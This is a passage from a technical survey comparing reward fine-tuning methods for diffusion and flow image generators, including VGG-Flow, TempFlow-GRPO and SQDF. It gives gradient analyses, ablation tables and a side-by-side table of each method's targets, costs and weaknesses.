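Taking the gradient on finished images is an important part of the redesign, because the change of weighting alone does not explain the improvement. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the full redesign did much better than VGG-Flow's original gradient with either of two milder schedules, t and t/2. A similar comparison for ∇-GFlowNet gave the same result.

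The evidence against the correction network is less clear for prior preservation. The full VGG-Flow had a slightly better trade-off between reward and distance from the base model in this test. Lee and colleagues consider the advantage too small and inconsistent to justify the extra memory the network needs. Diversity was similar with and without the network.

### Which gradient VGG-Flow uses

The framework's description of VGG-Flow does not match the method's published formula. According to Lee and colleagues, VGG-Flow multiplies the reward gradient by the full derivative of the one-step prediction, while ReFL replaces that derivative with the identity. But Liu and colleagues define the prediction as

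x̂₁ = x + (1 − t)·stop-gradient(v(x, t)).

The stop-gradient treats the velocity as a constant, so the derivative of x̂₁ with respect to x is the identity. Liu and colleagues say that this choice helps and that DreamFusion, an early score distillation method, inspired it.

Their formula has another stop-gradient around the whole reward gradient, which only prevents training from differentiating it again. Lee and colleagues analyse a version of the loss with this outer stop-gradient but not the inner one, which may explain the difference. The released code could also differ from the printed formula.

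If the formula is right, VGG-Flow and ReFL use the same kind of estimate and differ in which steps they train on, how they weight those steps and whether they pull towards the base model. The error barely affects the overall argument. In the normal example, the full derivative is t/D, with D = t² + (1 − t)², which gives 0.12 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and 1.10 at t = 0.9. The identity is far too large only at early steps, where VGG-Flow's weight of t² makes either version very small.

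Given the correction, the redesign mainly changes the image on which the reward gradient is computed, from a blurred prediction to a finished sample. It does not remove a derivative that VGG-Flow had been using.

### Spending samples where they help

Zeroth-order methods can reduce the noise in their gradient estimates by generating several continuations from the same state. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) does this for flow models. It generates a path with the deterministic ODE, returns to each intermediate state, adds one random step to create several branches, and completes each branch with the ODE. The branches from a state differ only in that one step's noise, so the method can attribute differences in their rewards to that step. It also gives more weight to steps with more noise.

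*TempFlow-GRPO* reports that, in tests that grouped pictures the same way as Flow-GRPO, branching and reweighting each improved performance and the method reached better results in less training time.

Lee and colleagues found that the method wasted samples by using six branches at every step. Its estimates are noisiest at late steps, and it then gives them a low weight and clips them heavily. In a test on Aesthetic Score, the researchers made the clipping limit comparable across steps, increased the number of branches from four at the start of denoising to ten near the end, and dropped the final step. The reward rose faster, with a similar trade-off against KL divergence.

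GenEval needs a different allocation of branches, because the early steps largely determine which objects appear and where. The GenEval runs used 6, 6, 8 and 10 branches at the first four steps and none later, where training only pulled the model towards the base model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.97, matching *TempFlow-GRPO* with an estimated fifth of the training compute.

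The final score is reliable, but the running-time comparison is approximate because Lee and colleagues did not rerun the baseline on GenEval. They read its learning curve from a published figure and estimated its running time from the time per step, excluding reward computation. They also concentrated branches at early steps, where each branch takes the most denoising to complete, so most of the estimated reduction in running time must come from learning in fewer rounds rather than from faster rounds.

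Scores on the individual GenEval tasks were similar to the baseline's, with counting slightly better (0.98 against 0.96) and matching colours to objects somewhat worse (0.87 against 0.91). Compared with the base model, CLIPScore rose from 0.289 to 0.316, but PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28. Better prompt following came with a small loss in general appeal, since simple pictures that GenEval's detector can recognise easily score higher.

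The idea also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps. Branching four ways only at every tenth step gave fewer but less noisy estimates than a policy gradient with one continuation at every step. It improved HPSv2.1 faster and gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

### SQDF

Soft Q-based Diffusion Finetuning (SQDF), the method in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, uses reward gradients with an explicit KL penalty but trains no value network. The soft Q-function of a denoising step is the expected reward after that step minus λ times the later KL penalties, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. Since the reward comes only at the end, this equals λ·V(x′), the temperature λ times the value of the next state x′.

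SQDF approximates it by the reward of a predicted finished picture, f(x′), and minimises

−dᵏ·r(f(x′)) + λ·KL(p_θ(x′ | x) ‖ p_base(x′ | x)),

where d is a discount below 1 and k is the number of steps remaining after x′. Writing x′ = μ_θ + τε lets the reward gradient reach the network through the mean μ_θ. This is the reparameterised policy gradient in the title. It needs a derivative of the reward, or of a learned substitute for it, but does not backpropagate through the later denoising steps.

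For a given reward gradient, the loss is lowest when μ_θ − μ_base = τ²·dᵏ·∇r(f(x′))/λ. This is ∇-GFlowNet's forward condition without the correction network and with dᵏ as the attenuation factor. The two methods therefore have nearly the same update, although they are derived from different theories.

The discount is one of SQDF's measures against over-optimisation. It reduces the influence of early steps, where the predictions are least reliable. With d = 0.95, for example, a step with k = 40 would receive 13% of the full reward signal. Without the discount, SQDF eventually reached a higher Aesthetic Score, but diversity and prompt-matching scores dropped significantly.

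*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* justifies the discount partly by arguing that early steps have little influence on the final image. Lee and colleagues disagree, arguing that early steps often determine the overall content. They see the discount as protection against bad estimates. If they are right, the discount would hinder learning for rewards that depend on objects and layout.

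SQDF also replaces the usual one-step prediction with a consistency model, a network trained to map a noisy state directly to the end of its deterministic path. This produces one sharp image instead of a blurred average. In the example with two samples, a perfect consistency model would map x = 0.5 to +1, which removes the false gradient.

A sharp prediction can still give the wrong value gradient, because it leaves out the other images that random denoising could produce. In the normal example with r(x) = −2x² and signal fraction 0.25, the deterministic path leaves every state unchanged, so the consistency model predicts x itself. This gives a gradient of −4x, while the blurred prediction gives −x and the true value gradient is −0.25x. The discount is therefore needed even when the consistency model is accurate.

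The last addition is a replay buffer, which keeps rare and high-scoring pictures for later updates. In an ablation on Aesthetic Score, the effects of the buffer and the consistency model were as follows.

| Version | Aesthetic Score | DreamSim diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Without the replay buffer | 8.06 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

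The consistency model clearly speeds up learning, but diversity is lower at the higher reward, so these figures do not show that it improves the trade-off between the two. The same applies to the buffer, which has little effect on diversity. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from reusing past samples in ∇-GFlowNet, so the case for a buffer in first-order training is weak.

SQDF's main experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Aesthetic Score and HPSv2, with three random seeds. At equal HPSv2 reward, SQDF had better prompt alignment and diversity than DDPO, DRaFT and ReFL. It also had mostly better trade-offs than versions of DDPO and DRaFT with KL penalties of several strengths. These comparisons did not include ∇-GFlowNet or Adjoint Matching, the methods closest to SQDF in aim.

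A harder test limited how often each method could query the true reward, here Aesthetic Score. SQDF and SEIKO each trained on a learned substitute for the reward, with the same two uncertainty bonuses, bootstrap and UCB. SEIKO is an earlier method that backpropagates directly with a KL penalty. PPO with a KL penalty, a policy gradient method, used the true reward.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
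|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The two bootstrap versions reached almost the same Aesthetic Score, but SQDF's ImageReward was 2.83 points higher and its diversity was more than twice as large. Neither method trained on ImageReward, so this is good evidence that SQDF exploited the learned reward less. Both have a KL penalty, which suggests that how a method uses the reward gradient can matter as much as the penalty.

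### The methods side by side

In the table, the target is the distribution each method would reach if it solved its own objective exactly. "Tilted" means p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)/Z. The compute requirements describe the main work in the published set-ups, which used different models and hardware.

| Method | Target | Reward gradient | Extra network | Main cost per update | Known bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
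| DDPO | highest average reward | no | none | many complete pictures, one reward value each | clipping; no pull towards the base model |
| DPOK | tilted | no | none required | complete pictures and base-model steps | omits the effect of a step on later penalties |
| Flow-GRPO | roughly tilted | no | none | 24 pictures per prompt, 10 steps each | temperature varies by prompt; ODE sampling changes the result |
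| TempFlow-GRPO | as Flow-GRPO, with reweighted steps | no | none | several completed branches per step | very noisy late estimates |
| ReFL | highest average reward | yes | none | backpropagation through one late step | blurred prediction; no pull towards the base model |
| DRaFT-1 | highest average reward | yes | none | backpropagation through the last step | ignores how earlier steps affect the picture |
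| DAG-DB | proportional to exp(r/λ) | no | flow network | reward of a prediction at every step | leaves out the base model |
| Residual DB | tilted | no | value network | as DAG-DB, plus the base model | unstable training |
| Relative trajectory balance | tilted | no | none; one learned log Z per prompt | both models' probabilities for whole paths | one noisy signal for all steps |
| ∇-GFlowNet | tilted | yes | correction network | three reward gradients at each of 5 steps out of 50 | blurred predictions; the correction stays near zero |
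| SQDF | tilted, before discounting | yes, or from a learned substitute | pretrained consistency model | one reward gradient per trained step | discount; one prediction replaces an average over outcomes |
| Adjoint Matching | tilted | yes | none | backward passes through the base model at all 40 steps | needs many small steps; lean adjoint exact only at the optimum |
| Efficient Adjoint Matching | tilted | yes | none | 10-step generation and a nearly free adjoint | noised pictures exact only at the optimum; approximate base score |
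| VGG-Flow | best balance of reward and steering cost | yes | value-gradient network | reward gradients at 5 of 20 steps | guess too weak in the linear example; finite differences |
| Truncated deterministic adjoint matching | no known distribution | yes | none | backward passes through the last few steps | early changes uncontrolled |
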